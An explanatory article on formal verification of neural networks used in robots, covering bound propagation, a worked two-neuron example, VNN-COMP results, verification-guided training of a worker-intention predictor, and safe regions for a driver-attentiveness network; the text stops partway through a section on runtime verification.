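# Neural network verification in robotics, from models of human behaviour to neural controllers

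## How neural network verification works and where robots use it

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a network's outputs satisfy a stated condition for every input in a given set. The set is usually infinite. It might contain all images that differ from a given photograph by a slight change in brightness, or all the positions and speeds a drone could have inside a room. The field extends formal methods, an older discipline in which computer scientists prove properties of programs and circuits instead of only testing them. Such proofs are useful in robotics because a wrong output can cause a collision.

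Neural networks do several jobs in a robot. A perception network turns camera images into labels or positions. A network that predicts human behaviour takes the last second or so of a person's movement and outputs where they will be next or which task they are about to start. A dynamics model takes the robot's present state and a candidate action and outputs the state that should follow, so a planner can test actions before the robot moves. A controller, also called a policy, maps the state or raw sensor readings directly to a command. The conditions worth proving depend on the network's job. For a perception network, the condition might be that the label does not change when the camera shifts slightly. For a controller, it might be that the commanded torque never exceeds the motor's limit.

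Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, worry that learned policies are hard to interpret, do poorly in situations unlike their training data, and can fail on inputs that someone has altered on purpose. They also point out that the growth in size and complexity that made learned robots useful makes them hard to analyse.

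People usually gain confidence in a network by running it on many inputs and checking the results. For a controller with five inputs, trying every combination of a hundred values per input takes ten billion runs and still leaves the points between those values unchecked. Three ReLU neurons (the standard kind, explained below) can create a narrow spike of any height in the network's output, and that spike can lie between two neighbouring test points, where the tests would miss it.

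Better searches follow the slope of the network towards bad outputs instead of sampling blindly. Searching for counterexamples is called falsification, and even these better searches can miss some. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from an annual contest in which the organisers run verification tools on shared problems. One problem set contained networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. SuperSimple, a baseline tool that searches by following slopes, found none of them, while α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the contest overall, found 45. The designers hid these counterexamples to defeat slope-following, so the numbers don't give a typical failure rate, but they do show that a search can find nothing even when dozens of violations exist.

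### What a verifier proves

Most of the networks in this field use a single nonlinear ingredient, the rectified linear unit: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and passes the result z through the ReLU. If z is positive, the neuron is active and outputs z unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Layer by layer, the network computes

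hᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ·hᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ),

where h₀ is the input, Wᵢ holds the weights of layer i and bᵢ its constants. The last layer normally leaves out the ReLU. Once someone fixes which neurons are active, only multiplication by constants and addition remain. So the whole network is a patchwork of linear pieces, with one piece for each pattern of active and inactive neurons that can occur.

The specification is the condition to be proved. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, write it as f(X) ⊆ Y, which means that for every input x in the set X, the output f(x) lies in the set Y. In their setting, linear inequalities define both sets, which covers boxes ("each joint angle within two degrees of the measured one") and half-spaces ("the score for *reaching* stays above the score for *walking away*"). People choose X, and the guarantee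 holds only for inputs in it. If X contains all hand positions within two centimetres of a recorded one, the proof doesn't cover a worker's hand that is three centimetres away.

A verification tool is sound if it never declares a false specification proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the specification holds. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, is both for ReLU networks, according to its developers' description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). They say that its computed output bounds always contain the true outputs and that it eventually reaches a yes or no. Soundness matters more for safety work, because an unsound tool can certify a dangerous controller, while a sound but incomplete one is merely inconvenient when it returns "unknown".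 The contest also admits unsound tools. For example, SobolBox estimates a network's output range by sampling and optimisation, and its developers describe its "property holds" verdicts as high-confidence but unsound.

### One small network, worked through

Take a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x)

The input x ranges over [−5, 3], and the specification requires the output to lie in [−2, 12]. Both sets come from an illustration by Wei and Liu, and f reproduces the intervals they compute. A sketch of the graph is enough to check the specification here. The graph falls from 10 at x = −5 to 0 at x = 0 and then climbs to 3 at x = 3, so the output range is [0, 10] and the specification holds. Nobody can sketch a network with thousands of neurons, so a program has to check the specification another way.

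The cheapest way is interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation. Start with the limits on the input and push them through one layer at a time:

- −x lies in [−3, 5], so ReLU(−x) lies in [0, 5], and twice that lies in [0, 10].
- x lies in [−5, 3], so ReLU(x) lies in [0, 3].
- The sum lies in [0, 13].

The interval [0, 13] extends beyond [−2, 12], so it neither proves nor refutes that the output stays within [−2, 12]. The value 13 never occurs, because it would require x = −5 at the network's left-hand neuron and x = 3 at its right-hand neuron, and both receive the same x. Interval arithmetic ignores that constraint, so its answer is an over-approximation, a set that contains all the true outputs plus some impossible ones.

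One remedy is to split the input set into pieces, here at x = −1. On [−5, −1], −x lies in [1, 5] and ReLU(x) is zero, so the output lies in [2, 10]. On [−1, 3], 2·ReLU(−x) lies in [0, 2] and ReLU(x) lies in [0, 3], so the output lies in [0, 5]. Both output intervals fit inside [−2, 12] and the two pieces cover all of X, which completes the proof.

Repeating this process automatically is called branch and bound. The program keeps a queue of pieces, takes the one at the front and computes an over-approximation of its outputs. If the over-approximation fits inside Y, the piece is finished. If the piece definitely contains a violation, the program stops and reports it. Otherwise, the program cuts the piece in two and puts both halves at the back of the queue. If the queue empties, the program has proved that all outputs lie in Y. If time runs out first, the result is "unknown".

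Smaller pieces give tighter bounds because more neurons are always active or always inactive on them. On [−5, −1] the left-hand neuron is always active and the right-hand one always inactive, so the interval [2, 10] is exact. On [−1, 3] both neurons remain undecided, but the bound happens to be good enough. A cut at 0 would have fixed the state of both neurons on each piece and given the exact ranges [0, 10] and [0, 3]. This suggests splitting on the state of a neuron instead of on the input, with one case where the neuron is active and another where it is inactive. Input splits suit networks with a handful of inputs. For an image with thousands of pixels, halving the range of one pixel changes almost nothing, and neuron splits usually work better. According to its entry in Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

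The other remedy is to stop throwing away the connection to x. Linear bound propagation bounds each neuron by straight lines instead of fixed numbers. Suppose the quantity z entering a neuron lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The best linear upper bound on ReLU(z) over that range is the line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u):

ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

For the left-hand neuron z = −x, l = −3 and u = 5, so ReLU(−x) ≤ 5(3 − x)/8. For the right-hand neuron z = x, l = −5 and u = 3, so ReLU(x) ≤ 3(x + 5)/8. Put together:

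f(x) ≤ 2·5(3 − x)/8 + 3(x + 5)/8 = (45 − 7x)/8

This line slopes downward, so its maximum over [−5, 3] is 80/8 = 10, at x = −5. This is below 12, which proves the upper limit without any split. The x terms from the two neurons partly cancelled, which cannot happen with intervals.

Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on ReLU(z), but the choice of α can decide whether the proof of the lower limit succeeds. Choosing α = 0 for both neurons gives f(x) ≥ 0, which is above −2. Choosing α = 1 for both gives f(x) ≥ −2x + x = −x, which drops to −3 at x = 3, so the proof fails. A good verifier therefore tunes the slopes. The α in α,β-CROWN stands for this step, which optimises the bounds by gradient ascent, and the β stands for a way of feeding the assumptions made in neuron splits back into the bounds.

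*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) states the tool's task slightly differently, as showing that some function F is positive everywhere on a box. The example's upper limit fits this form if we set F(x) = 12 − f(x). The line that bounds f from above then gives F(x) ≥ (51 + 7x)/8, whose smallest value on the box is 2, at x = −5. Finding the minimum of a linear function on a box only requires checking the sign of each coefficient. This takes so little computation that the tool can bound tens of thousands of pieces at the same time on a graphics processor.

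### The exact encoding, and why it gets expensive

Bounds can be too loose. It's also possible to describe a ReLU exactly, at the price of a variable that may only take the values 0 and 1. Let a be 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive, and let l and u bound z as before. Then y = ReLU(z) holds exactly when

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

When a = 1, the last line becomes y ≤ z. Combined with y ≥ z, this gives y = z, and since y ≥ 0, z must be non-negative. When a = 0, the third line becomes y ≤ 0. Combined with y ≥ 0, this gives y = 0, and since y ≥ z, z must be zero or negative. Writing one such block per neuron, plus linear equations for the weighted sums, turns the whole network into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard solvers accept it directly.

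The small network has two such variables and four patterns. "Left active, right inactive" restricts x to [−5, 0], where f(x) = −2x reaches at most 10. "Left inactive, right active" restricts x to [0, 3], where f(x) = x reaches at most 3. The other two patterns, both active and both inactive, can only happen at x = 0, where f is 0. So the solver gets the exact range [0, 10]. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, instead of only 0 or 1, the last two inequalities reduce to y ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), the same line that linear bound propagation uses.

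The number of patterns can double with each neuron that the bounds leave undecided, so ten undecided neurons mean up to 1,024 cases, and 300 mean up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Within a single pattern, the problem is a linear program, the optimisation of a linear quantity under linear inequalities, which algorithms can solve in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) covers the extreme case of a network whose only activation is the identity, where the question reduces to linear programming because there are no ReLUs. The difficulty comes from the undecided ReLUs, so exact solvers start by computing bounds, because a neuron whose interval doesn't cross zero needs no 0/1 variable.

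Almost certainly, no algorithm can avoid the case explosion for every network. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, introduced one of the early exact verifiers and claimed that the verification problem is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds them in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found flaws in the original argument and repaired them. The problem they studied is to decide whether some allowed input leads to an output in a specified region. A verifier uses the forbidden outputs as that region, and the network passes if no allowed input leads there.

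Their hardness proof uses 3SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a formula is true, where each clause joins three conditions with "or". Small groups of ReLU neurons can compute "not", "or" and "and" as long as every input is exactly 0 or 1. Network inputs can also take values in between, so the construction needs a part that excludes them. The part in the original proof did not exclude them. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues repaired the same step differently in a later version. With the step repaired, a method that could quickly answer the verification question for every ReLU network could also quickly solve every 3SAT problem.

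Verification remains NP-hard even for networks with one layer and one output. It can be done in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit, but that doesn't help with networks that keep growing. NP-hardness describes the worst case, though, and trained networks may be much easier to verify. Even networks constructed from hard problems can be manageable. VNN-COMP 2026 included 100 networks built from random 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools decided all of them.

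Practical verifiers differ mainly in how they ration the case splits. The algorithm of *Reluplex* adapts the simplex method for linear programs and guesses a neuron's state only when it has to, going back if the guess leads to a contradiction. Marabou, a later tool from much of the same group, continues that line. NeuralVerification.jl is a library in the programming language Julia that collects implementations of many published methods, which makes it handy for comparing them on small networks. α,β-CROWN puts linear bounds first and splits in bulk on the graphics processor. Li and colleagues argue that solvers based on logic or mixed-integer programs scale poorly because they make little use of such hardware. Some of them develop α,β-CROWN, so one might discount that a little, but the contest results agree with them. (The tool still hands some smaller networks to a mixed-integer solver.)

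### One pass, many steps, and probabilities

Everything so far concerns a single pass through a network: one input goes in, one output comes out. A proof that a steering network never commands more than thirty degrees is a proof of this kind, and it doesn't show that the car stays on the road. For that one has to reason about the closed loop, in which each command changes the state that the controller receives next. If π is the controller and D the dynamics, the state x turns into

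g(x) = D(x, π(x))

after one step, then g(g(x)) after two, and so on. Li and colleagues treat g as one large function and bound it over a box of starting states, exactly as in the example above. The resulting box then serves as the input set for the next step. Any slack in the first box carries over into the second, and over many steps the boxes can swell until they prove nothing. Closed-loop reachability is the set of techniques for keeping that growth in check. It also brings in an assumption that a single-pass proof doesn't have: D has to describe the real robot. If D is itself a neural network fitted to data, the proof is about the fitted model, and someone must separately bound the difference between model and machine.

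Some verification methods give statistical guarantees instead of worst-case proofs. The worked example gives a worst-case proof that no x in [−5, 3] breaks the limit. Conformal prediction uses held-out data to draw an error region around a prediction, so that the region contains the true value with a chosen probability. Randomised smoothing derives its guarantee from the network's outputs on many noisy copies of an input. Both methods can handle larger networks. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, includes a conformal mode for networks and inputs too large for its exact analysis, and its developers note in a paper by Kaulen and colleagues that this mode offers only probabilistic guarantees.

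A probabilistic guarantee allows some misses, and how much they matter depends on the use. With a 95 per cent region and ten predictions a second, one would expect a miss every two seconds on average. The 95 per cent figure also assumes that future data resemble the held-out data. But a worst-case proof isn't simply stronger, because it covers only inputs in the set X, and a robot may encounter others.

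### How large a network current tools can handle

VNN-COMP is the best public evidence of how verification tools perform. In the 2026 contest, each benchmark (a set of related queries) nominally had six hours in total. Its proposers set the time limit for each query, and the average limit ranged from about twenty seconds to an hour across benchmarks. Tools ran on rented cloud machines with either 64 processor cores or a graphics card. Thirteen tools took part, but Marabou did not. α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025. Ladner and colleagues credit it with correct answers to 3,164 of the 3,373 queries on the main track, or 94 per cent. Vibecheck, which its two developers produced in two months with an AI coding assistant, followed closely with 3,108.

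The selected benchmarks, with the robot-related ones first, give an idea of scale. The time limits are averages, calculated from the total budget where the organisers list no single figure.

| Benchmark | What the network does | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per query | Decided by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Controller, stability function and learned dynamics of a planar quadrotor | 275 | 6 | about 27 s | 80 of 80 |
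| cersyve | Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | about 90 s | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| MetaRoom | Indoor object recognition while the camera moves | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | about 210 s | 99 of 100 |
| TinyImageNet | Image classification | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| ViT | Image classification with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
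| VGGNet-16 | Image classification | 138 million | 150,528 | about 20 min | 18 of 18 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet-16, which has 138 million parameters, but failed on more than a third of the queries about transformers two thousand times smaller. The difficulty depends heavily on the size of X, and some of the VGGNet-16 queries vary only a single pixel. Architecture also matters, because a transformer's attention mechanism contains nonlinearities that are harder to bound than a ReLU. MetaRoom seems the most encouraging entry for robotics because it deals with an actual moving camera and networks of practical size, but it covers only camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, far less than the shake of a camera on a moving robot.

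In the transformer row, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had removed the queries for which they found counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT also received ten penalties for incorrect answers on other benchmarks. All 200 proofs may be correct, but α,β-CROWN's 123 is the safer figure until someone independently confirms ACT's result.

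Penalties were not rare. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, had 94 and a tool called nnenum had 58, while α,β-CROWN had one. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as wrong verdicts, so they overstate the number of false proofs. Still, even if an algorithm is sound, the program that implements it can have bugs. Rounding is another source of error, because many proofs treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, while the robot runs it in finite precision. A longer-term goal of the organisers is for tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

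Verification has become much faster, as the aircraft networks of ACAS Xu show. Each has 300 neurons, close to what a small robot controller might use. When researchers first verified properties of these networks, the queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools each decided all 186 queries, taking at most 116 seconds per query, and PyRAT needed one to three seconds for each of the first forty or so. That is fast enough for a check before deployment, but a robot that issues a command every ten milliseconds would send 100 to 300 commands while one of those PyRAT queries ran.

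## Using verification to train a predictor of a worker's intentions

In *Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems*, Changliu Liu (2023) asks whether an intention predictor should give the same answer for every small change to a hand's path. An intention predictor is a network that takes a short stretch of a worker's movement and labels what the worker is doing, such as *reaching* for a part or *assembling* two parts. Liu, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, works on robot arms that share a bench with people. If the arm's software detects early that a worker is reaching for something, it can plan the arm's motion to suit.

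For images, it mostly makes sense to require a constant label on a small set X around each input, because a handwritten 7 is still a 7 if someone slightly brightens a few pixels. But for a hand's path, lifting the wrist a few centimetres more over a third of a second can turn an assembling motion into the start of a reach. The predictor should change its label in that case, so a proof that it never does would certify a mistake.

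An adversary is an altered input that flips the network's label, and its root is the original input. *IADA* (Liu and Liu, 2021) sorts adversaries by their true label. A true adversary has the same true label as its root, so the network is wrong to change it, while a false adversary belongs to a different class. *Data-Efficient Behavior Prediction for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ruixuan Liu, 2021) gives an example of a false adversary whose root was a stretch of assembling. The altered path had much more vertical movement, and an expert labelled it reaching.

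This makes it hard to write a specification for human behaviour. To use the form f(X) ⊆ Y, someone has to know the correct label for everything in X, and nobody has a formula for where assembling ends and reaching begins. Changliu Liu sees a similar gap in image recognition, where a tool can check robustness around sampled pictures of pandas, but the user cares about all such pictures. IADA, the method she developed with Ruixuan Liu, doesn't need a formula because it has a person label one path at a time.

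### How IADA works

IADA stands for iterative adversarial data augmentation. It is meant for small data sets, because nobody can afford to record every worker doing every task. It uses a verifier during training, when no robot is waiting for the next command. One round goes like this:

1. Train the network f for a while on the recorded data.
2. Take a recorded path x₀ and let a verifier solve the problem: minimise ‖x₀ − x′‖∞ over all paths x′, subject to ‖x₀ − x′‖∞ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x₀). The symbol ‖·‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single coordinate. The solution x′ is the nearest path to which the network gives a different label. If there is none within ε, move on to the next recorded path.
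3. If x′ lies further than a set distance d from x₀, show it to an expert, who labels it. The expert also sees closer paths if a separate group of networks classifies them as ones that a person could interpret. For the remaining paths, the program simply copies the label of the root.
4. Add the paths that the expert labelled to the recorded data for good, so that they can serve as roots later. Put the others, including any that the expert could not label, into a temporary set with the label of their root. The program empties this set before the next round.
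5. Retrain on both sets and repeat. Original recordings come first in the queue, and among those, the ones whose label flips most easily.

A small d means more work for the expert and fewer wrong labels. If the expert never sees a path, the method becomes a version of adversarial training, which alters inputs and trains the network to keep the old label. If the expert sees every path, it becomes ordinary data collection at points the verifier picks.

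Adversarial training usually looks for the change within ε that most increases the loss. Liu and Liu look for the smallest change that flips the label, because they assume that a path whose label flips easily is hard for the network to classify. Their verifier, MIPVerify, uses the exact mixed-integer encoding, so x′ is the nearest path with a different label.

A made-up example with a single input, the wrist's rise, shows why the expert matters. Suppose a path counts as reaching if the rise is more than about 5.5 cm. The training data contain one path with a rise of 4 cm, labelled assembling, and one with a rise of 12 cm, labelled reaching. Suppose also that training always puts the network's dividing line halfway between the nearest examples of the two classes, here at 8 cm, and that ε is 5 cm.

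Starting from the 4 cm path, the verifier finds that the label flips at 8 cm. The expert labels the 8 cm path as reaching, which makes it a false adversary, and retraining moves the line to 6 cm, where the verifier finds the next flip. The expert labels this path as reaching too, and retraining moves the line to 5 cm. The expert labels the 5 cm path as assembling, so it is a true adversary, and the line settles between 5 and 6 cm. Without the expert, the program would have labelled the 8 cm path as assembling and moved the line to 10 cm, further from the correct position than where it started.

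### What the two experiments found

For the first experiment, three people each did five LEGO assembly tasks three times while a camera above the desk recorded them at about 30 frames a second. The predictor took the last ten positions of each wrist, about a third of a second of movement, and classified the movement as assembling, reaching, retrieving or abnormal. Each position had three coordinates, so the network had 60 inputs. With a single hidden layer of 32 neurons, it had about 2,000 parameters, roughly the size of the smaller control networks in VNN-COMP.

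Liu and Liu compared IADA with ordinary training and with COAP, a provably robust training method. COAP over-approximates the set of outputs the network can produce for inputs within ε of a recorded input, and trains the network to give all those inputs the recorded label.

| Epochs | Ordinary training | Provably robust training | Adversarial training with copied labels | IADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
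| 500 | 81.99% | 77.94% | 82.53% | 82.53% |
| 1,000 | 85.92% | 77.95% | 81.99% | 85.48% |
| 2,000 | 85.26% | 81.66% | 84.06% | 88.75% |
| 3,000 | 82.97% | 83.95% | 82.31% | 89.52% |
| 4,000 | 82.86% | 83.95% | 68.56% | 90.83% |
| 5,000 | 81.55% | 83.95% | 58.52% | 92.03% |

The last row overstates IADA's advantage because ordinary training peaked at 1,000 epochs and then overfitted, fitting quirks of its training data and getting worse on new data. In practice, anyone using ordinary training would stop early. IADA's lead over ordinary training's best score of 85.92 per cent is about six percentage points, rather than more than ten, which is still a useful gain.

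The column for copied labels is probably the most informative. It comes from an earlier version of the results, which Changliu Liu reproduces in her slides. The figures for ordinary training and IADA are the same in both versions. With copied labels, accuracy fell to 58.52 per cent, far below ordinary training, because the added paths had wrong labels, according to the accompanying text. On handwritten digits, where false adversaries are rare, the same kind of training improved accuracy.

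In the second experiment, Liu and Liu trained the same small type of network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. After 1,000 epochs on 3,000 images, IADA reached 89.60 per cent, compared with 88.30 per cent for provably robust training and 87.60 per cent for ordinary training. Its lead over the next-best method was 1.3 points, much smaller than in the LEGO task. This fits the idea that an expert's labels help most where false adversaries are common, although the two tasks also differ in other ways.

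The LEGO table does not show how much of the gain comes from the verifier and how much from having more labelled data. Liu and Liu compared the two on a toy problem, in which the network had to learn the outline of some shapes in the plane from 500 points. After 50,000 epochs, ordinary training scored 97.78 per cent. Training with about 5,000 extra points placed at random scored 98.99 per cent, and IADA, with the same number of extra points placed by the verifier, scored 99.51 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from the extra labels, although the verifier's choice of points halved the remaining errors.

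The verifier may help more when the training data have large gaps. Ruixuan Liu repeated the toy problem with half of each shape missing from the training data. Ordinary training never got above 93.81 per cent, while IADA reached 99.54 per cent. Recordings of people also have gaps, since no data set covers every worker's habits. But in the toy problem, a program supplied the labels using the shapes' true outlines, and no such program exists for reaching and assembling.

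### A better classifier without a guarantee

IADA uses proofs to choose training data, which makes the classifier more accurate but doesn't guarantee that it predicts people's intentions correctly. The network still mislabels about one LEGO path in twelve. Each verifier result applies only to the network from that round, because retraining changes the weights. Running the verifier again on the finished network would show how far each path can change before its label flips, but not whether the label is right. Liu and Liu expect the added data to cover the true boundary between the classes eventually, but they leave the proof to future work, and such a proof would have to assume that the expert is always right.

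Ruixuan Liu turned the distance δ to the nearest label change into a confidence score, the probability that random sensor noise stays below δ. The noise in the experiment had a standard deviation of about 0.017, so a δ of 0.05 gives a confidence of 99.7 per cent. The formula treats the noise as a single number, although the path has 60 coordinates, so the score is better for ranking predictions than as a literal probability. The provably robust network's predictions had high scores whether they were right or wrong, which shows that a stable prediction can still be incorrect. After training with IADA, wrong predictions tended to have lower scores, so a robot could use the score to decide when to ignore a prediction.

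Carnegie Mellon University says one aim of the wider project, which Ford sponsored from 2020 to 2022, was to "soundly verify the uncertainty associated with the prediction". This is a harder goal because it requires a proven limit on how wrong the predictor can be, which IADA doesn't provide.

The evidence for accuracy is also narrower than the data set suggests. The LEGO experiment trained the predictor on one person's first two trials of one task and tested it on that person's third. Ruixuan Liu's plots of the test show about 900 predictions, which is about 30 seconds of movement at 30 frames a second. Successive predictions share nine of their ten wrist positions, so they are far from 900 independent tests. The experiment shows whether the predictor recognises the same person repeating the same task, but a factory would want to know how well it works for someone new, which requires testing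 on people who are not in the training data.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) partly addressed that in a later study, *Proactive Human-Robot Co-Assembly*, by putting a predictor trained with IADA on a Kinova Gen3 robot arm. The arm held a container with holes on four sides, and the worker had to insert twelve blocks. When the worker reached for a block, the arm turned the matching side towards them. This predictor had two hidden layers of 32 neurons and was trained on data from two people. Those two and three others then worked with the arm.

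They finished the task in 66 seconds on average, compared with 78 seconds when they had to command each move of the arm themselves. This is encouraging, but the average includes both the three newcomers and the two people who had supplied the training data. The test also compared the predictor only with an arm that waits for commands, so one can't tell whether a predictor from ordinary training would have saved as much time.

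Liu and colleagues relied on a separate safety controller, not the predictor, to prevent collisions. The controller tracked the distance between the arm and the worker's body and changed the arm's motion when the distance became too short. In one trial, a worker reached for a block while the arm was still moving towards him, and the arm stopped approaching and moved aside. A wrong label therefore mainly delays the work. This design seems the right way to use a predictor with error rates of several per cent.

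### The expert's labour and the training time

Training with IADA took about 100 times as long as ordinary training on the LEGO data, about 20 times as long on handwritten digits, and five to seven times as long on the toy problem. On the digits and the LEGO data, the verifier and the expert together took more than 85 per cent of that time. Liu and Liu call the comparison slightly unfair because their verifier ran in a different programming language from the rest of the code, and the figures include the time spent passing data between the two. They also expect training to take longer with larger networks.

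The computing time matters less than the expert's time. Training happens once, before the robot starts work, and verifiers have become much faster since 2021, but the expert still labels paths at the same speed. The experiments allowed the verifier to examine up to 5,000 paths per round, and the distance rule sends the expert those that differ most from the recordings. False adversaries are also much more common in intention prediction than with images, so copying labels to save labour is riskier here.

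The labels are also uncertain. Ruixuan Liu writes that labelling is subjective and shows several paths that the expert could not label. The expert saw each path drawn over a camera image, which hides movement towards or away from the camera. For one altered path, the thesis gives the expert's label as "reaching" in the text but "retrieving" in the caption. This may be a slip, but the two labels are easy to confuse for paths like these. Ruixuan Liu's suggested remedies include showing the path in two and three dimensions at once, or generating a video of the altered movement.

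### SafeSCAD and its safe regions

SafeSCAD, a project on cars that share the driving with a person, instead tried to prove something about the finished network. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021) describes a system in which sensors record the driver's eye movements, heart rate and other signals, along with the state of the car. A neural network uses these data to estimate how attentive the driver is. Specifically, according to the University of York, it predicts how quickly the driver would respond to a request to take over. A conventional controller, which the researchers formally verified, then decides whether to alert the driver or change the car's speed.

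Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, explain how to verify such a network. Proving a constant label around individual readings covers only small areas, so they start from groups of readings. A clustering program divides the data into groups whose members all have the same label, for example *slow*, *medium* or *fast* response. A verifier such as Marabou then takes the centre c of each group and finds a radius r within which the network's label cannot change:

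for every x with ‖x − c‖ ≤ r, f(x) = f(c).

They call the resulting ball a safe region. Unlike IADA's results, this proof applies to the network that will run in the car. A constant label is also more plausible in the middle of a group than around an arbitrary reading, because several recorded readings there already have the same label.

Calling the ball "safe" overstates the result, though. The proof shows only that the network gives one label throughout the ball, not that every driver whose readings fall in it would really respond at that speed. The recorded readings support the label at the points where they lie, but nobody has checked it between them. If the ball contains a false adversary, the proof guarantees that the network mislabels it.

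The proof also doesn't cover readings outside the balls, and there can be many of these. With ten inputs, a region that spans half the range of each input contains less than a thousandth of all possible combinations. Real readings cluster together, so the share of actual driving inside the regions could be much higher, but someone would have to measure it. Readings near the border between two labels are the most likely to fall outside, and the network is also most likely to be wrong about them.

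Grese and Pasareanu also describe a weaker check, which they call targeted robustness. The verifier proves only that one particular wrong label never appears nearby, rather than that the label stays constant. In their example, a reading labelled *fast* never becomes *slow*. Ensuring that *slow* never becomes *fast* seems more important for safety, because a controller that mistakes a slow driver for a fast one might leave out an alert. Targeted robustness suits human behaviour better than requiring a constant label does. The person writing the specification doesn't have to say exactly where *slow* turns into *medium*, only which readings are so clearly slow that *fast* would be a dangerous answer.

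Grese and Pasareanu suggest also using safe regions as guards while the car is driving, so that the controller relies more on a prediction when the current reading lies inside one. This takes little computation, because the verifier runs in advance and the car only has to compare the reading with a list of centres and radii. Outside the regions, the controller needs another rule. Alerting the driver every time would be cautious, but drivers might start to ignore the alerts if they were frequent.

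## Verifying a human motion predictor while the robot runs

A program can list Grese and Pasareanu's safe regions in advance because the car's network doesn't change while the car is driving. But some predictors of human motion adjust a subset of their weights after each observation of how a person moved, to fit that person better, and a proof about the old weights doesn't cover the new ones.

A proof can also stop applying while the weights stay fixed, for example when a worker in a hurry moves faster than in any input in X.

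### Is adaptation worth the trouble?

If a fixed predictor worked as well as an adaptable one, it would need to be verified only once. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2020) compared the two kinds on a real robot in *Experimental Evaluation of Human Motion Prediction*. A small industrial arm fetched computer parts from a table while a person's right hand made one of four prescribed movements nearby. To create a worst case, the researchers told the person to ignore the robot, with emergency brakes in place for safety. A Kinect depth camera tracked the wrist about 20 times a second. Each predictor used the last three wrist positions and a label for the type of movement to estimate the next three positions, up to about 0.15 seconds ahead.

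The four predictors were fixed and adaptable versions of a linear model and a small neural network. All four learned from 30 recordings of each movement. The neural network had one hidden layer of 40 neurons. Its adaptable version kept the first layer fixed and corrected the 360 weights of the last layer after each measurement, using recursive least squares, a standard method for updating linear models. The robot did 80 trials with each predictor and another 80 without prediction.

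| Predictor | Mean prediction error | Mean distance between person and robot | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear | 0.468 m | 0.921 m | 0.354 |
| Fixed neural | 0.230 m | 0.549 m | 0.398 |
| Adaptable linear | 0.145 m | 0.558 m | 0.574 |
| Adaptable neural | 0.121 m | 0.560 m | 0.547 |
| No prediction | – | 0.255 m | 0.659 |

The efficiency score compares how close the arm stays to its target with how close it would stay if nobody were there, so a score of 1 would mean that the person didn't delay the arm at all.

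Adaptation roughly halved the neural network's error. The adaptable network had the lowest error of the four and the steadiest results, although the adaptable linear model scored slightly higher on efficiency. Without prediction, the average distance was below the 0.3 metres that Zhao and colleagues treat as the minimum for safety. The fixed linear model kept the arm furthest away, but it had the worst predictions and the lowest efficiency. A large distance may therefore only mean that the robot is avoiding places where the hand won't be.

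The adaptable predictors' efficiencies of 0.55 and 0.57 are still below the 0.66 measured without prediction, although Zhao and colleagues write that adaptation brings efficiency back to that level. An average error of 12 centimetres is also large for such a short prediction, because a hand moving at one metre per second covers only 15 centimetres in that time. They don't report how many people took part, so it's hard to tell how well the predictors adapt to different people. Still, the gap between fixed and adaptable predictors is wide enough to make it worth keeping adaptation and finding a way to verify the predictors as they change.

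### A proof for the present moment

Wei and Liu propose repeating the proof while the robot runs. Their test case is a predictor that takes three of a person's past velocities and outputs the next three. Each velocity has three components, so the network has nine inputs and nine outputs. It has four layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer. If the four layers include the output layer, the network has 300 hidden neurons, as many as the ACAS Xu aircraft networks.

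The input set X contains all triples of past velocities in which every component stays below 1 and changes by less than 0.1 from one step to the next. The output set Y requires every predicted component to stay below 5 and to change by less than 10 between steps. (These numbers have no units in the paper.)

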